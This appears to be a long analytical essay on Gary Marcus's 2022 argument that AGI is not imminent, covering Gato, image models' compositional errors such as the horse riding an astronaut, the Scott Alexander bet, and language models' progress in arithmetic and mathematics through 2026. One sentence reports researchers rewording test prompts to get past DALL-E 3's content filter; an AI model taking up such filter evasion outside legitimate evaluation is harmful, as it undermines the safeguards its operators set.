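# Gary Marcus's 2022 Scientific American argument that artificial general intelligence is not imminent

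## What the article said and what it answered

*Artificial General Intelligence Is Not as Imminent as You Might Think* is an essay by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. Scientific American published it online on 6 June 2022 and carried a revised version in its October print issue. Marcus defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI with "the flexibility and resourcefulness of human intelligence". He argued that it was still a long way off, because the celebrated systems of that spring kept failing in ways that he and other academics had pointed out for years. He was responding to a burst of excitement over new models from DeepMind, OpenAI and Google, and in particular to a DeepMind researcher's announcement that "the game is over".

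Marcus is a professor emeritus at New York University and founded a machine learning company that Uber bought, according to the author's note to his 2025 Fortune commentary, *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*. He wrote the book *Rebooting AI* with the computer scientist Ernest Davis. In *'Not on the Best Path'*, Leah Hoffmann counts him among the best-known sceptics of generative AI.

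### The systems of spring 2022

The oldest of these systems was OpenAI's GPT-3, a large language model, which is a neural network that learns from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, and *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) showed that it could attempt a new task from a few typed examples, with no retraining. On 4 April 2022 Google announced PaLM, a much larger language model with 540 billion parameters, in a post by Narang and Chowdhery (2022), *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)*. PaLM dates from the same period as Marcus's essay, but the essay does not name it.

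The same month, OpenAI presented DALL-E 2 in *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (2022). DALL-E 2 is a text-to-image model, which makes a picture from a written description (a prompt). Google's Imagen, another text-to-image model, followed in May. *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (2022) reported that enlarging the part of Imagen that reads the prompt improved results much more than enlarging the part that draws the picture.

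DeepMind, the AI laboratory of Google's parent company Alphabet, announced Gato on 12 May in *A Generalist Agent* (2022). A single network, with the same parameters for every task, could play Atari games, caption photographs, chat, and stack blocks with a real robot arm. In the paper of the same title, Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) described how they turned every kind of data into one kind of sequence. Text became word fragments, images became small square patches, button presses became whole numbers, and continuous readings, such as the forces at a robot's joints, went into one of 1,024 numbered bins. A transformer, the type of network behind GPT-3, then learned to predict the next item wherever that item was text or an action.

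Gato learned by imitation. For games and simulated robots, the examples came from specialist agents, each trained by trial and error on its own task. To set Gato a task, the researchers fed it part of a recorded demonstration. The network then received an observation, produced an action, and repeated this with each new observation.

Gato was trained on 604 tasks. It had about 1.2 billion parameters, less than a hundredth of GPT-3's count, because a bigger network would have been too slow to control the robot arm in real time. Reed and colleagues scored it on each control task on a scale from 0% for random play to 100% for the specialist's performance. Gato scored above 50% on more than 450 of the 604 tasks, which was the figure most people quoted, and 50% or less on the remaining tasks, up to about 150. On Atari it equalled or beat the average human at 23 games. The single-game agents that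 had supplied its training examples outperformed it, and a network of the same design that learned only Atari beat the average human at 44. Reed and colleagues described Gato's dialogue and captioning as "rudimentary".

The team also tested Gato on tasks outside its training, which is closer to what AGI would require. Every block-stacking example in the training data had put red on blue. After 500 demonstrations of blue on green, Gato managed the new task 60% of the time, against 0.5% for a network trained from scratch. But it needed that extra round of training, since showing it a demonstration in the prompt did little in early tests. And a smaller version of Gato got no benefit from its earlier training on Atari boxing, which the team had held out of the training data.

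They trained the network at three sizes and were encouraged that the larger ones did better on the same amount of data. They concluded that "we can build a useful general-purpose agent" by "scaling up and iterating". Scaling here means improving a model by enlarging it and giving it more data and computation.

### "The game is over"

The press reaction was quick and mixed. The Next Web's *DeepMind's astounding new 'Gato' AI makes me fear humans will never achieve AGI* (2022), an opinion piece of 13 May, compared Gato to a games console that stores 600 games, rather than to one game that can be played 600 ways. Its author doubted that AGI would arrive in our lifetimes.

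Nando de Freitas, a research director at DeepMind and one of the Gato paper's senior authors, replied the next day in a Twitter thread, which The Next Web reprinted. "My opinion: It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" he wrote. He listed what scale involved: models that are bigger, safer, more efficient with computation and faster at producing output, with smarter memory, more types of input, innovative data, and learning both online and offline. Solving "these scaling challenges", he wrote, is what will deliver AGI. He called for research on them, such as S4, a network design for longer memory. He considered "Philosophy about symbols" unnecessary because he saw symbols as tools that large networks could easily make and use.

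De Freitas ended the thread by saying that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, and the computer scientist Rich Sutton were both right. Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* argues that general methods which exploit more computation eventually beat methods built on human expertise. De Freitas considered this lesson sweet rather than bitter, and said he had learned it a decade earlier from Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer.

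De Freitas's claim was stronger than the Gato paper's, and broader than "make it bigger". He acknowledged that memory, data and efficiency are research problems, but declared that the argument over which kind of research would lead to artificial general intelligence was finished. News coverage left some of this out. Cuthbertson (2022), in *'The Game is Over'*, a report for The Independent, ran under a headline that described DeepMind itself as on the verge of human-level AI, although de Freitas had written "my opinion". Further down, Cuthbertson also reported that when a researcher asked how far Gato was from passing a real Turing test (holding a conversation that a judge cannot tell from a human's), de Freitas answered "Far still."

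### Marcus's first reply

Marcus answered within days in his newsletter, in *The New Science of Alt Intelligence*. "Alt Intelligence" was his name for work that uses huge amounts of data, much of it from human behaviour, as a substitute for intelligence, without asking how people think. He called the belief that enlarging such systems leads to AGI "Scaling-Uber-Alles", but immediately conceded that the label was not entirely fair, since de Freitas knew that size alone would not be enough.

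The post is more careful than its slogans. Marcus concluded that "scaling hasn't worked yet" and presented the idea that it still might as de Freitas's theory. He called it fair game for people to pursue different hypotheses, including this one, but objected to dismissing the others too early. The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Steven Pinker had described the failures he had in mind in separate articles in 1988, and he thought these failures had persisted despite enormous growth in data and network size. He thought Sutton was almost right about the past but an unreliable guide to the future. Marcus had long campaigned to build explicit symbol manipulation into AI, and he took de Freitas's remark about symbols as a probable dig at that. He asked, in effect, why big networks still failed on phrases like "red cube on blue cube" if they handled symbols so easily.

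That phrase tests compositionality, working out the meaning of a whole from its words and the way they are combined. Marcus illustrated this in another post, *Did GoogleAI Just Snooker One of Silicon Valley's Sharpest Minds?*, with "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants", which use the same words for two different scenes. A system that only registers which words are present cannot tell the two phrases apart.

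Others also doubted de Freitas. The Decoder's *Deepmind* quotes Murray Shanahan, a senior scientist at DeepMind, who wrote that he saw "very little in Gato to suggest that scaling alone" would reach human-level generalisation. Shanahan was less certain than Marcus. He also said "Maybe scaling is enough. Maybe", and was glad that the company was "working in multiple directions". The Decoder's *General AI through scaling* reported that Yann LeCun, then Meta's AI chief, said on 17 May that scaling alone would not be enough and that some of the necessary concepts were still missing. Unlike Marcus, LeCun concluded that nobody could say how long it would take, because nobody was sure how many concepts were missing.

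### The essay's argument

Three weeks later Marcus made the case to a general audience. Quotations from here on come from Scientific American's revised text of October 2022 unless marked otherwise.

Marcus granted that AI-generated images were getting more realistic, that speech recognition often coped with noise, and that machines may someday be as smart as people, or smarter. But he said the field was stuck on two old problems, "getting AI to be reliable and getting it to cope with unusual circumstances". The second concerns outliers, situations unlike those in a system's training data.

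Most of his examples illustrate the first problem. Gato gave one correct caption for a photograph of a baseball pitcher, then two that added players who were not in it. Marcus called these errors hallucinations (output that presents something false or absent as real). He wrote that Gato had no idea what was in the picture beyond "rough approximations" based on the picture's similarity to others. DALL-E 2 and Imagen mixed up who or what was on top. GPT-3 wrote fluently but struggled with basic arithmetic and produced nonsense about eating socks. To illustrate the second problem, he cited a Tesla on Autopilot that did not slow for a worker carrying a stop sign, although it could recognise people and stop signs separately. Like the image generators, it handled an arrangement of familiar parts badly.

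Marcus attributed the errors to three flaws in deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on data. He said the patterns it learns are "superficial not conceptual", its results are hard to interpret, and those results are hard to use together with other processes, such as memory and reasoning. The first flaw matters most to his argument because it suggests that the errors come from a problem more data might not fix.

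Marcus also criticized the corporations that by then employed the biggest research teams. In his view, they had "no incentive to play fair" and had turned to "publication by press release". He said the result was "demoware", software that looks good in a demonstration but may not be good enough for the real world.

The complaint about peer review is overstated. The GPT-3 paper appeared at NeurIPS, a leading peer-reviewed conference, in 2020. The Gato paper links to its reviews on OpenReview, a public reviewing site, and a journal later published *PaLM*. Reed and colleagues also reported Gato's shortfall against specialist agents among their main results. Marcus was more justified in saying that outsiders know "only what the companies want us to know". DeepMind was not offering Gato to any users, so outsiders could not test it for failures that the paper did not mention.

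Marcus argued that companies had shown off driverless cars, automated radiologists and all-purpose digital agents but never delivered them. He wrote that AI would therefore "likely experience a winter of deflated expectations", and that investment would dry up if the two core problems remained.

His remedy was basic research. He wrote that companies were caught in a "local minimum", where every small step looks worse even though something much better lies further off. They were using tools they poorly understood to chase benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for scoring and comparing systems. He quoted the Harvard computer scientist Les Valiant, for whom the central challenge was "to unify the formulation of ... learning and reasoning", and asked researchers to work out how to build systems that do both at once. He did not explain in the essay how to do this, though in the newsletter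 post he at least pointed to symbols and to the study of human cognition.

The errors Marcus described, such as a 2022 system confusing two cubes, do not show how long AI systems will keep making them. The blogger Scott Alexander raised this objection in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*. Marcus accepted that each GPT model had been better than the one before. Alexander asked why, if GPT-2 could solve 20% of all the reasoning problems a person might be given and GPT-3 could solve 40%, the improvement should stop before some later model reached 100%. Marcus's argument depends on the errors being different in kind from those that scaling removes. His evidence for that was mainly that they had persisted since 1988, which is suggestive, but the steady improvement is evidence against it.

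### What changed between June and October

The June text said that general-purpose, human-level AI was "still light-years away". By October, the wording had changed to "likely decades away". The listing for an audio edition dated 6 October, *Artificial general intelligence is not as imminent as you might think* (2022), also uses "decades".

This small edit made the claim testable. The June phrase used light-years, which measure distance, so no date could show it to be wrong. "Decades" literally means at least two, which puts AGI in the 2040s or later, though "likely" is a hedge. That fits what Marcus said elsewhere that year. "Things might change in fifty or even twenty years", he said in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk weighed in on artificial general intelligence*.

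The revision also dropped a sentence about Elon Musk, who had said he would be surprised if AGI did not arrive by 2029. Three days before the essay first appeared, Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) had offered to bet against that date in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*.

The table separates Marcus's claims about the state of AI in 2022 from his predictions, only one of which is conditional.

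| Claim in the October 2022 text | Type |
|---|---|
| Current systems are unreliable and cope badly with outliers | Description |
| Deep learning finds superficial patterns, is hard to interpret and combines poorly with memory and reasoning | Description |
| Companies have publicised driverless cars, automated radiologists and all-purpose digital agents without delivering them | Description |
| AGI is "likely decades away" | Forecast, unconditional |
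| AI will "likely experience a winter of deflated expectations" | Forecast, unconditional |
| Investment will dry up | Forecast, conditional on unreliability and the failure to cope with outliers remaining unsolved |

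## Pictures of a horse riding an astronaut

Marcus gives two examples of image models drawing the right things in the wrong arrangement. DALL-E 2 could not reliably put a red cube on top of a blue cube, and when people asked Imagen for a horse riding an astronaut, it put the astronaut on the horse. The two errors probably had different causes, because the models process captions differently.

### How a caption steers each model

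DALL-E 2 relies on CLIP, an earlier OpenAI model that turns a picture or a caption into a list of numbers called an embedding. OpenAI trained CLIP to give a picture and its caption similar embeddings. In DALL-E 2, one network uses the caption to predict the CLIP embedding of a picture that would fit it. A second network starts from random noise and removes it bit by bit until it has a picture that matches the embedding.

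The whole scene therefore has to pass through one short summary, which can include red, blue and two cubes without including which cube is which colour. CLIP's training probably did little to prevent this, because a rough list of a photograph's contents is usually enough to match the photograph to its caption.

In *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents*, OpenAI's researchers also suspected the CLIP summary. They gave CLIP finished pictures instead of captions and had the second network redraw them from the summary. The redrawn pictures often swapped colours between objects, and in one case the relative sizes were wrong. The researchers had also kept a way for the second network to read the caption directly, hoping this would help it attach properties to objects, but it helped little. GLIDE, an earlier OpenAI model that doesn't use the CLIP summary, struggled less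 with the cubes. One design choice therefore contributed a good deal to the cube error, which makes the error weak evidence about deep learning in general.

Imagen has no such bottleneck. Google passed the caption through T5-XXL, a language model trained only on text, which produces a sequence of embeddings. The drawing network uses the entire sequence as it generates the image. Google's researchers reported in *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* that the results got noticeably worse when they reduced the sequence to a single embedding. Information about word order can therefore reach the drawing network, but the network still has to learn how word order changes the picture from training images that presumably include many people on horses and almost no horses on people.

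Google's researchers had included "A horse riding an astronaut" in DrawBench, their set of 200 difficult prompts. They put it in a category of conflicting scenes and acknowledged that both Imagen and DALL-E 2 struggled with that category. Another category came from prompts that Marcus and two colleagues had published the month before.

### What the reworded prompt showed

*Horse rides astronaut* describes four failed attempts by Imagen to draw a horse riding an astronaut. Defenders of the model had offered excuses on Twitter. One joked that it had the wrong training set, and another suggested that it had enough common sense to reject the request. Then Behnam Neyshabur, a scientist at Google, got Imagen to draw the scene by rewording the prompt.

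Marcus argued that because Imagen could draw the scene, the excuses for its failure didn't hold, and the fault had to lie in how it connected language to images. He thought this also cast doubt on its successes, since Imagen might have got "an astronaut riding a horse" right through something closer to keyword matching, without really using the grammar.

The first step is sound, because if a model can draw a scene, an inability to draw it can't explain its failure. But Marcus then concluded that the only remaining explanation was that Imagen did not understand the original prompt, which is too strong. Imagen may have registered the word order weakly, and the usual arrangement may have influenced it more. A more explicit prompt would then be enough to change the result. That would be a partial grasp of word order, which further training can strengthen. Marcus acknowledged that his evidence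 was thin. Google had not let him use Imagen, and he called his analysis "science from the tea leaves" rather than a proper experiment.

He also saw no principled reason to think that Imagen's design differed meaningfully from DALL-E 2's, since both take in a phrase as a string and neither builds a grammatical tree from it. Google's comparisons suggest otherwise. Its judges found Imagen's pictures closer to the caption than DALL-E 2's in seven of DrawBench's eleven categories, with large leads on colours and positions. The researchers also compared two models with different text encoders, T5-XXL and CLIP's. Judges preferred the T5-XXL model in all eleven categories, so a better text encoder helped a lot even without grammatical trees.

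### How often the models failed

Marcus, Davis and Aaronson (2022) had already tested DALL-E 2 on 14 deliberately hard prompts in *A very preliminary analysis of DALL-E 2*, looking at ten pictures for each. At least one picture was fully correct for five of the prompts, but no prompt produced ten correct pictures. When a caption named two or three objects, DALL-E 2 almost always drew them all. It generally showed a requested feature somewhere in the picture, though not always on the right object. The researchers pointed out that the proper measure depends on the use. A graphic artist can choose the best of ten pictures, but safety-critical work requires a much higher standard.

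A larger study with outside judges came later that year. In *Testing Relational Understanding in Text-Guided Image Generation*, Conwell and Ullman (2022) combined 15 basic relations, such as "in", "on", "pushing" and "helping", with objects and characters chosen mostly at random to make 75 short prompts like "a box on a knife". They kept the first 18 pictures that DALL-E 2 produced for each prompt, 1,350 in all, and 169 people selected the ones that matched.

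The judges accepted 22.2% of the pictures on average. They accepted 16.9% for physical relations and 28.4% for relations in which someone acts, and no single relation reached an average of 50%. The differences between prompts with the same relation are more informative. Judges accepted 87% of the pictures for a child touching a bowl, but only 11% for a monkey touching an iguana. DALL-E 2 could easily draw a spoon in a cup but not a cup on a spoon. Conwell and Ullman concluded that even its successes probably came from having seen many similar pictures. These results support Marcus's suspicion of keyword matching much better than four pictures of astronauts do.

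Three years later, Fu, Lee and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on DALL-E 3, OpenAI's next model, in *Evaluating Compositional Scene Understanding in Multimodal Generative Models*. They used the same 75 prompts but slightly reworded a third of them to get past the content filter. DALL-E 3 did better than DALL-E 2 on every relation. For "in", "on" and "near", judges accepted more than 80% of DALL-E 3's pictures on average, compared with less than 40% of DALL-E 2's.

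The team then swapped the roles in 30 of the prompts, so that a tiger chasing a rabbit became a rabbit chasing a tiger. Acceptance fell significantly overall. It hardly changed for "near" and "touching", where a swap leaves the meaning the same, but it fell sharply for "on", "in" and "chasing". Acceptance was also low for most prompts that combined two relations. So the horse-and-astronaut problem was smaller than before but still there.

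Fu and colleagues suspected that the reversed scenes were simply rarer in the training data. To check, they used GPT-3 to estimate how likely each sentence was and compared the estimates with the judges' verdicts. The correlation was only 0.09, where 1 would be a perfect match. Either a sentence's probability is a poor measure of how unusual the picture is, or rarity is not the main cause. The team had also switched off the feature that uses GPT-4 to rewrite a user's prompt before it goes to DALL-E 3. That was the right choice for testing the image model, but ordinary users may have got better results.

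### A bet on five pictures

While researchers were measuring the problem, Scott Alexander bet $100 that it would go away. He had written in 2022 that he expected such errors to disappear "with a few months of future research". A commenter called Vitor replied that the errors came from not having an internal model of the world, and that fixing them seemed "AI-complete", meaning about as hard as building human-level AI.

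Alexander gave the terms of the bet in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. On 1 June 2025, the best available image model would get five prompts and ten tries at each. One prompt asked for a stained glass picture of a woman standing in a library with a raven on her shoulder that has a key in its mouth. Another asked for an astronaut holding a fox that wears lipstick. Alexander would win if, for at least three of the five prompts, at least one of the ten pictures was right in every detail. The writer Gwern would settle any dispute.

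The title of that post was premature. Alexander gave Imagen three out of five in September 2022, but readers objected. Professional data labellers at the company Surge gave it only one, and he agreed to wait. *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* sets out the scores at each stage.

| Date | Model | Score out of 5 | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 1 (Alexander had said 3) | Surge |
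| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 | Surge |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 | Alexander, with Gwern's agreement |

GPT-4o got all five right on the first try, a much higher standard than one in ten. Vitor's prediction was wrong, unless GPT-4o was close to human-level AI. Alexander also tried a harder prompt, which asked for a fox with lipstick, a basketball under its arm, a newspaper with a particular headline, and a raven on its shoulder with a key in its mouth. GPT-4o couldn't get it quite right. Alexander compared GPT-4o to a person who hears a long instruction once and has to hold it all in memory, but admitted he could not prove the comparison.

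### Can a company train for the test?

Marcus had returned to his own example shortly before Alexander declared victory. In *Image generation*, he asked Google's new Imagen 4 for a horse riding an astronaut in June 2025, and all four attempts failed. It also muddled a stack of coloured blocks, as the original Imagen had in 2022. OpenAI's o3 did better on some of the old examples, but when he asked ChatGPT for a tree on top of a monkey, it drew a tree growing out of the monkey.

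In *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepted that Alexander had won the bet but denied that it showed mastery of compositionality, as Alexander had claimed. A company can create extra training data for any problem it knows about, and the five prompts had been public for three years. To show that the general problem remained, Marcus asked GPT-4o for a picture of five characters in a row on a stage: a person with one arm, a dog with five legs, a three-headed bear, a child carrying a donkey, and a doctor carrying a bicycle without wheels. It failed four times running. He predicted that people would still easily find such counterexamples at the end of 2027 because of "limitations inherent in LLMs".

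He's right that five known prompts cannot establish mastery, and people do reuse famous prompts. *Spectral Evolution Search* (2026), a paper on getting better pictures out of existing models, still includes "A horse riding an astronaut" among its sample prompts, along with one that Marcus, Davis and Aaronson wrote in 2022 about Abraham Lincoln and George Washington exercising.

But the idea that companies patched the known prompts fits poorly with Marcus's own retest. The horse and astronaut prompt was the most notorious in the field, and Google had put it in its own benchmark. If companies routinely trained for known prompts, Imagen 4 should have passed, but it failed. Marcus also fairly reported that GPT-4o succeeded on at least one prompt outside the bet's five, a nightclub scene in which a scientist balances a red basketball on a blue frisbee. The five-character prompt is much harder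 than Alexander's prompts as well as newer, so we can't tell whether novelty or difficulty caused the failure. Separating the two would take fresh prompts as difficult as the old ones, and neither Marcus nor Alexander tried enough of those to settle the question.

Targeted training can make an image model much better at arranging objects as requested. *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?* (2026) reports an experiment in which an existing model received extra training that rewarded correct pictures. Before this training, when asked for two objects in a given arrangement, such as one to the left of the other, the model drew both objects in 40% of its pictures and arranged them correctly in 39% of those. Afterwards, it drew both in 96% and arranged them correctly in 98% of those. The share of fully correct pictures therefore rose from about 16% to about 94%.

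This partly supports Marcus, since a company that knows about a weakness can evidently fix it with training. But the model learned more than a handful of stock pictures, because it did about equally well with "left of", "right of", "above" and "below". Still, people can describe far more than four relations between two objects.

### Whether scaling can close the gap

Alexander had taken his early result as some evidence that "simple scaling and normal progress" were enough. Vatsa, Bharati and Singh (2026) surveyed negation, counting and spatial relations in *Right Looks, Wrong Reasons*, which appeared at the AI conference AAAI. They concluded instead that scaling cannot close the gap and that models need a fundamentally different design.

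Vatsa and colleagues mainly argue that models do worse at combining skills than their success at each skill would predict. If a model handled each of the three skills correctly 70% of the time, and the skills were independent, it would get a prompt that needs all three right about 34% of the time. They argue that the real figure is lower, around 20% in their illustration, because the demands interfere with each other. They attribute this to training data in which such combinations hardly ever occur, and to networks that work with continuous quantities when the task requires discrete logic. They add that no efficient general method is known for arranging many objects under many constraints.

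That last point proves too much, because it applies equally to human illustrators, who manage ordinary requests without solving the general problem. The direct evidence on scaling is also dated. Vatsa and colleagues base their claim that larger models show the same collapse on the 2023 DALL-E 3 paper and the 2024 Stable Diffusion 3 paper, which both predate GPT-4o's 2025 pictures. And the extra-training experiment shows that a model can learn to arrange two objects almost perfectly without a new design.

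None of this vindicates scaling in the narrow sense of making models bigger, though. The gain in that experiment came from a different kind of training, and OpenAI had improved DALL-E 3 partly by writing better captions for its training pictures. Alexander's bet shows that image models improved quickly, but not how much of the improvement came from size.

### The models of 2026

By April 2026, a horse riding an astronaut had become easy enough to generate that people were adding to the original joke. Willison (2026), a software developer who likes to test models by asking for a pelican on a bicycle, posted a picture that another user had made with OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.0. The prompt asked for a horse riding an astronaut, who rides a pelican, which rides a bicycle. All four were in the right order, though the astronaut had strangely long, gripping toes and the model had added an unrequested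 road sign reading "WHY ARE YOU LIKE THIS". This is one picture that someone chose to share, so we can't infer a success rate from it, but it shows that the model could handle a chain of three "riding" relations, two of them absurd, from a plain description.

Scores on simple prompts have risen too. GenEval, a 2023 benchmark, tests properties such as the colours, counts and positions of a few objects, so it covers prompts like the one about red and blue cubes. *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) reports that the best score has risen from 0.61 at GenEval's launch to about 0.90.

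Their own benchmark, GenOlympiad, published in October 2026, seems to give a very different result. It has 801 prompts, and under its strict rule a picture scores only if it meets every hard requirement. The best image model, Google's Nano Banana Pro, scored 23.9 out of 100. The similarity between this score and the 22.2% from 2022 does not mean that nothing has changed.

Hu and colleagues chose GenOlympiad's prompts because models fail on them. They started from about 1,600 ideas that Claude Opus 5 brainstormed from examples of known failures, then tried candidates on five leading image models. They kept a prompt only if fewer than three of the five got full marks and the average score was low. The prompts average 199 words. One asks for 23 dice whose faces add up to 131, and another for a compass on a boat with its needle pointing at the setting sun. Conwell and Ullman used prompts a few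 words long and did not select them for difficulty. A low score on GenOlympiad shows that hard prompts still exist, but it doesn't measure how often a current model would draw a cup on a spoon when asked.

OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.5 scored 14.9 on its own and 33.0 when the language model GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote each prompt first. The largest gain, from 6.5 to 55.8, came on prompts where the picture depends on a calculation, as with the dice. Scores on prompts that call for accurate written text rose from 30.4 to 62.2. GPT-Image-2.5 could evidently draw many of these scenes once another model had worked out what should be in them.

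This is Neyshabur's trick again, and it supports the same inference, that the image model could often draw the scene but had trouble getting from the words to a plan for the picture. This time, a second model does the rewording automatically. That makes much weaker the objection Ernest Davis raised in 2022, in an email Marcus quoted, that fiddling with prompts until one works is no basis for reliable AI.

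But it doesn't disappear, since two-thirds of the pictures still failed. Rewriting did not help with spatial and 3D reasoning, the category closest to Marcus's complaint, where the strict score fell from 18.4 to 12.5. Some of that drop may be chance, since a second run without rewriting scored 16.5, but there is no sign of a gain.

Hu and colleagues also had language models write code that draws the picture. GPT-6 Astra scored 40.5 this way, and 26.7 on the spatial prompts, though the pictures were less attractive than those from the best image models. Marcus could cite this result in his favor because code is explicit symbol manipulation, and de Freitas could cite it because a large network wrote the code.

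Repeating Fu and colleagues' role-reversal test on the 2026 models would give the most direct evidence of whether they can draw a horse riding an astronaut. *Seeing vs. Believing* (2026) comes close. It used a language model to write prompts for Google's Gemini image model, describing scenes with subject and object swapped. But the pictures were meant to test whether other models could interpret them, so the study leaves open how often the image model draws such scenes incorrectly.

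Marcus's forecast has a year to run and looks likely to come true. At least half of the GenOlympiad team's 1,600 ideas were too hard for most of the leading image models, so failures were not hard to find in October 2026 for people looking for them. But the forecast never defined "easy", and a 199-word prompt about dice is a far more demanding test than one about two cubes. Even if the forecast comes true, that would not confirm the reason he gave, because people could keep finding failures whether the cause is an inherent limit of language models or just a lack of training on those tasks so far.

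## False statements, arithmetic and reasoning

Marcus took two of his examples, Gato's baseball captions and the sentence about eating socks, from the companies' own papers, and both look a little different in context.

Marcus's essay in Scientific American called the captions Gato's "top three guesses", but they were not ranked. Reed and colleagues had published the first three captions that Gato generated for each picture, using a setting that adds some randomness, and had not picked out the good ones. This makes the example slightly worse for Gato, because people don't expect a runner-up guess to be right, whereas here two of three ordinary attempts described players who were not in the photograph. But three captions of one photograph are far too few to estimate how often Gato invented people.

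The sock sentence comes from OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 with extra training on human feedback. OpenAI's researchers asked InstructGPT why it is important to eat socks after meditating, to show that it sometimes answers as if a false premise were true. Its answer listed several theories from unnamed experts, then added that no hard scientific evidence supported any of them. Marcus quoted part of one sentence and attributed it to GPT-3. The original GPT-3's answer, also printed in the paper, was that eating socks means "tasting the essence of enlightenment".

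The researchers suspected that InstructGPT accepted false premises because few of its training prompts contained any, and they expected that deliberately collecting such prompts would greatly reduce the problem. Newer models soon handled this particular question. In *Constitutional AI* (December 2022), one strongly recommended not eating socks at all, and in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023), another warned of choking. But Anthropic had trained those models to avoid harmful answers, so they may have improved more at spotting dangerous advice than at spotting false premises.

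### From sums to word problems

GPT-3 did arithmetic well with short numbers and very badly with longer ones. These are its scores from *a survey on GPT-3* (2022), rounded to whole percentages, with and without solved examples in the prompt.

| Task | Without examples | With examples |
|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | 77% | 100% |
| Two-digit subtraction | 58% | 99% |
| Three-digit addition | 34% | 80% |
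| Three-digit subtraction | 48% | 94% |
| Four-digit addition | 4% | 26% |
| Five-digit addition | 1% | 9% |
| Two-digit multiplication | 20% | 29% |

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* interpreted GPT-3's scores on longer numbers as a sign of "at least some capacity to generalize". That's fair, since GPT-3 couldn't have got a quarter of four-digit sums right by luck. But a child who has learned to carry can add five-digit numbers almost as well as three-digit ones, and GPT-3 clearly couldn't. According to *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey of the research, one reason was that these models split long numbers into unpredictable chunks. Their accuracy also closely followed how often the numbers appeared in ordinary text, which fits Marcus's description of "superficial" patterns.

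Marcus told Hoffmann that he had found something similar in 1998. He trained a small network to copy its input, using only even numbers written in binary. It could copy some new even numbers but consistently failed on odd ones. Every even binary number ends in 0, so the network had never had to produce a final 1. He concluded that networks are good at filling gaps between their training examples but bad at going beyond them.

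*Limitations of Language Models in Arithmetic and Symbolic Induction* (2022), which appeared two months after his essay, partly supports this. A model called DeBERTa learned to add numbers of up to five digits almost perfectly but scored 0% on longer ones. Another system in the same study, which learned from demonstrations of every elementary step, scored 100% at every length tested, up to 30 digits. So whether a network can generalize beyond its examples depends partly on how it is taught.

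Google had shown the value of written steps before Marcus's essay appeared. In April 2022, Narang and Chowdhery reported that PaLM solved 58% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school word problems, compared with a previous best of 55%. They estimated that children aged nine to twelve average about 60%. The prompt contained eight problems with the working written out, and PaLM then wrote out its own working. The model predicts each new line from the text so far, including its own working, so it can take one small step at a time. PaLM was hardly reliable, since it got 42% of the problems wrong, but by leaving it out Marcus gave readers a dated picture of machine reasoning.

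Researchers also began to hand the calculation to a computer. In *PAL* (2022), a language model wrote its working as a short Python program, which a computer then ran to get the answer. Most of the advantage disappeared when the model had to work out the program's result itself, because it was good at setting up the calculation but bad at carrying it out.

The next big change was reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the kinds of reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. The model can learn to try another method or check its work without a person writing out each solution. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was the first well-known model trained this way.

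*Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) shows how much accuracy in arithmetic depends on working through the steps. In its test, which required the first 15 significant digits to be right, GPT-5 got 97.8% of multiplications right at its highest reasoning setting and 14.2% at its lowest. Most people would also do much better with pen and paper. But longer reasoning did not guarantee accuracy, since Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro got only 42.2% right at its highest setting.

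### The mathematics of 2026

By 2026 the tests had moved from school problems to research mathematics. The hardest level of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, is Tier 4. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the revised Tier 4. When Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%.

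On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) quotes a statement that he found the proof "working with Claude", Anthropic's language model. The proof consists of 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks whether each step follows logically from earlier ones.

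The Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain Lean's shared library of mathematics, certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people compiled the code. Two tools confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several independent checkers verified the proof itself.

Alpöge guided Claude for months, so Claude did not work alone. According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), Konstantin Kakaes contrasted this work in Quanta Magazine with OpenAI's October release of 377 mathematical results, most of which came from a single prompt.

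This part of Marcus's essay is out of date. He was right that GPT-3 struggled with arithmetic, but that isn't evidence of what language models can do now. It's also hard to see how a system that had learned only superficial patterns could contribute to a proof that draws on decades of number theory. Marcus could reply that mathematics suits AI unusually well because a program can check the answers. That's a good explanation of why progress there was so fast, and it raises the question of how well AI does in areas where answers are harder to check.

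### Why models guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, begin their explanation of hallucination with the first stage of training, when a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. They argue that this stage produces false statements even if every sentence in the text is true.

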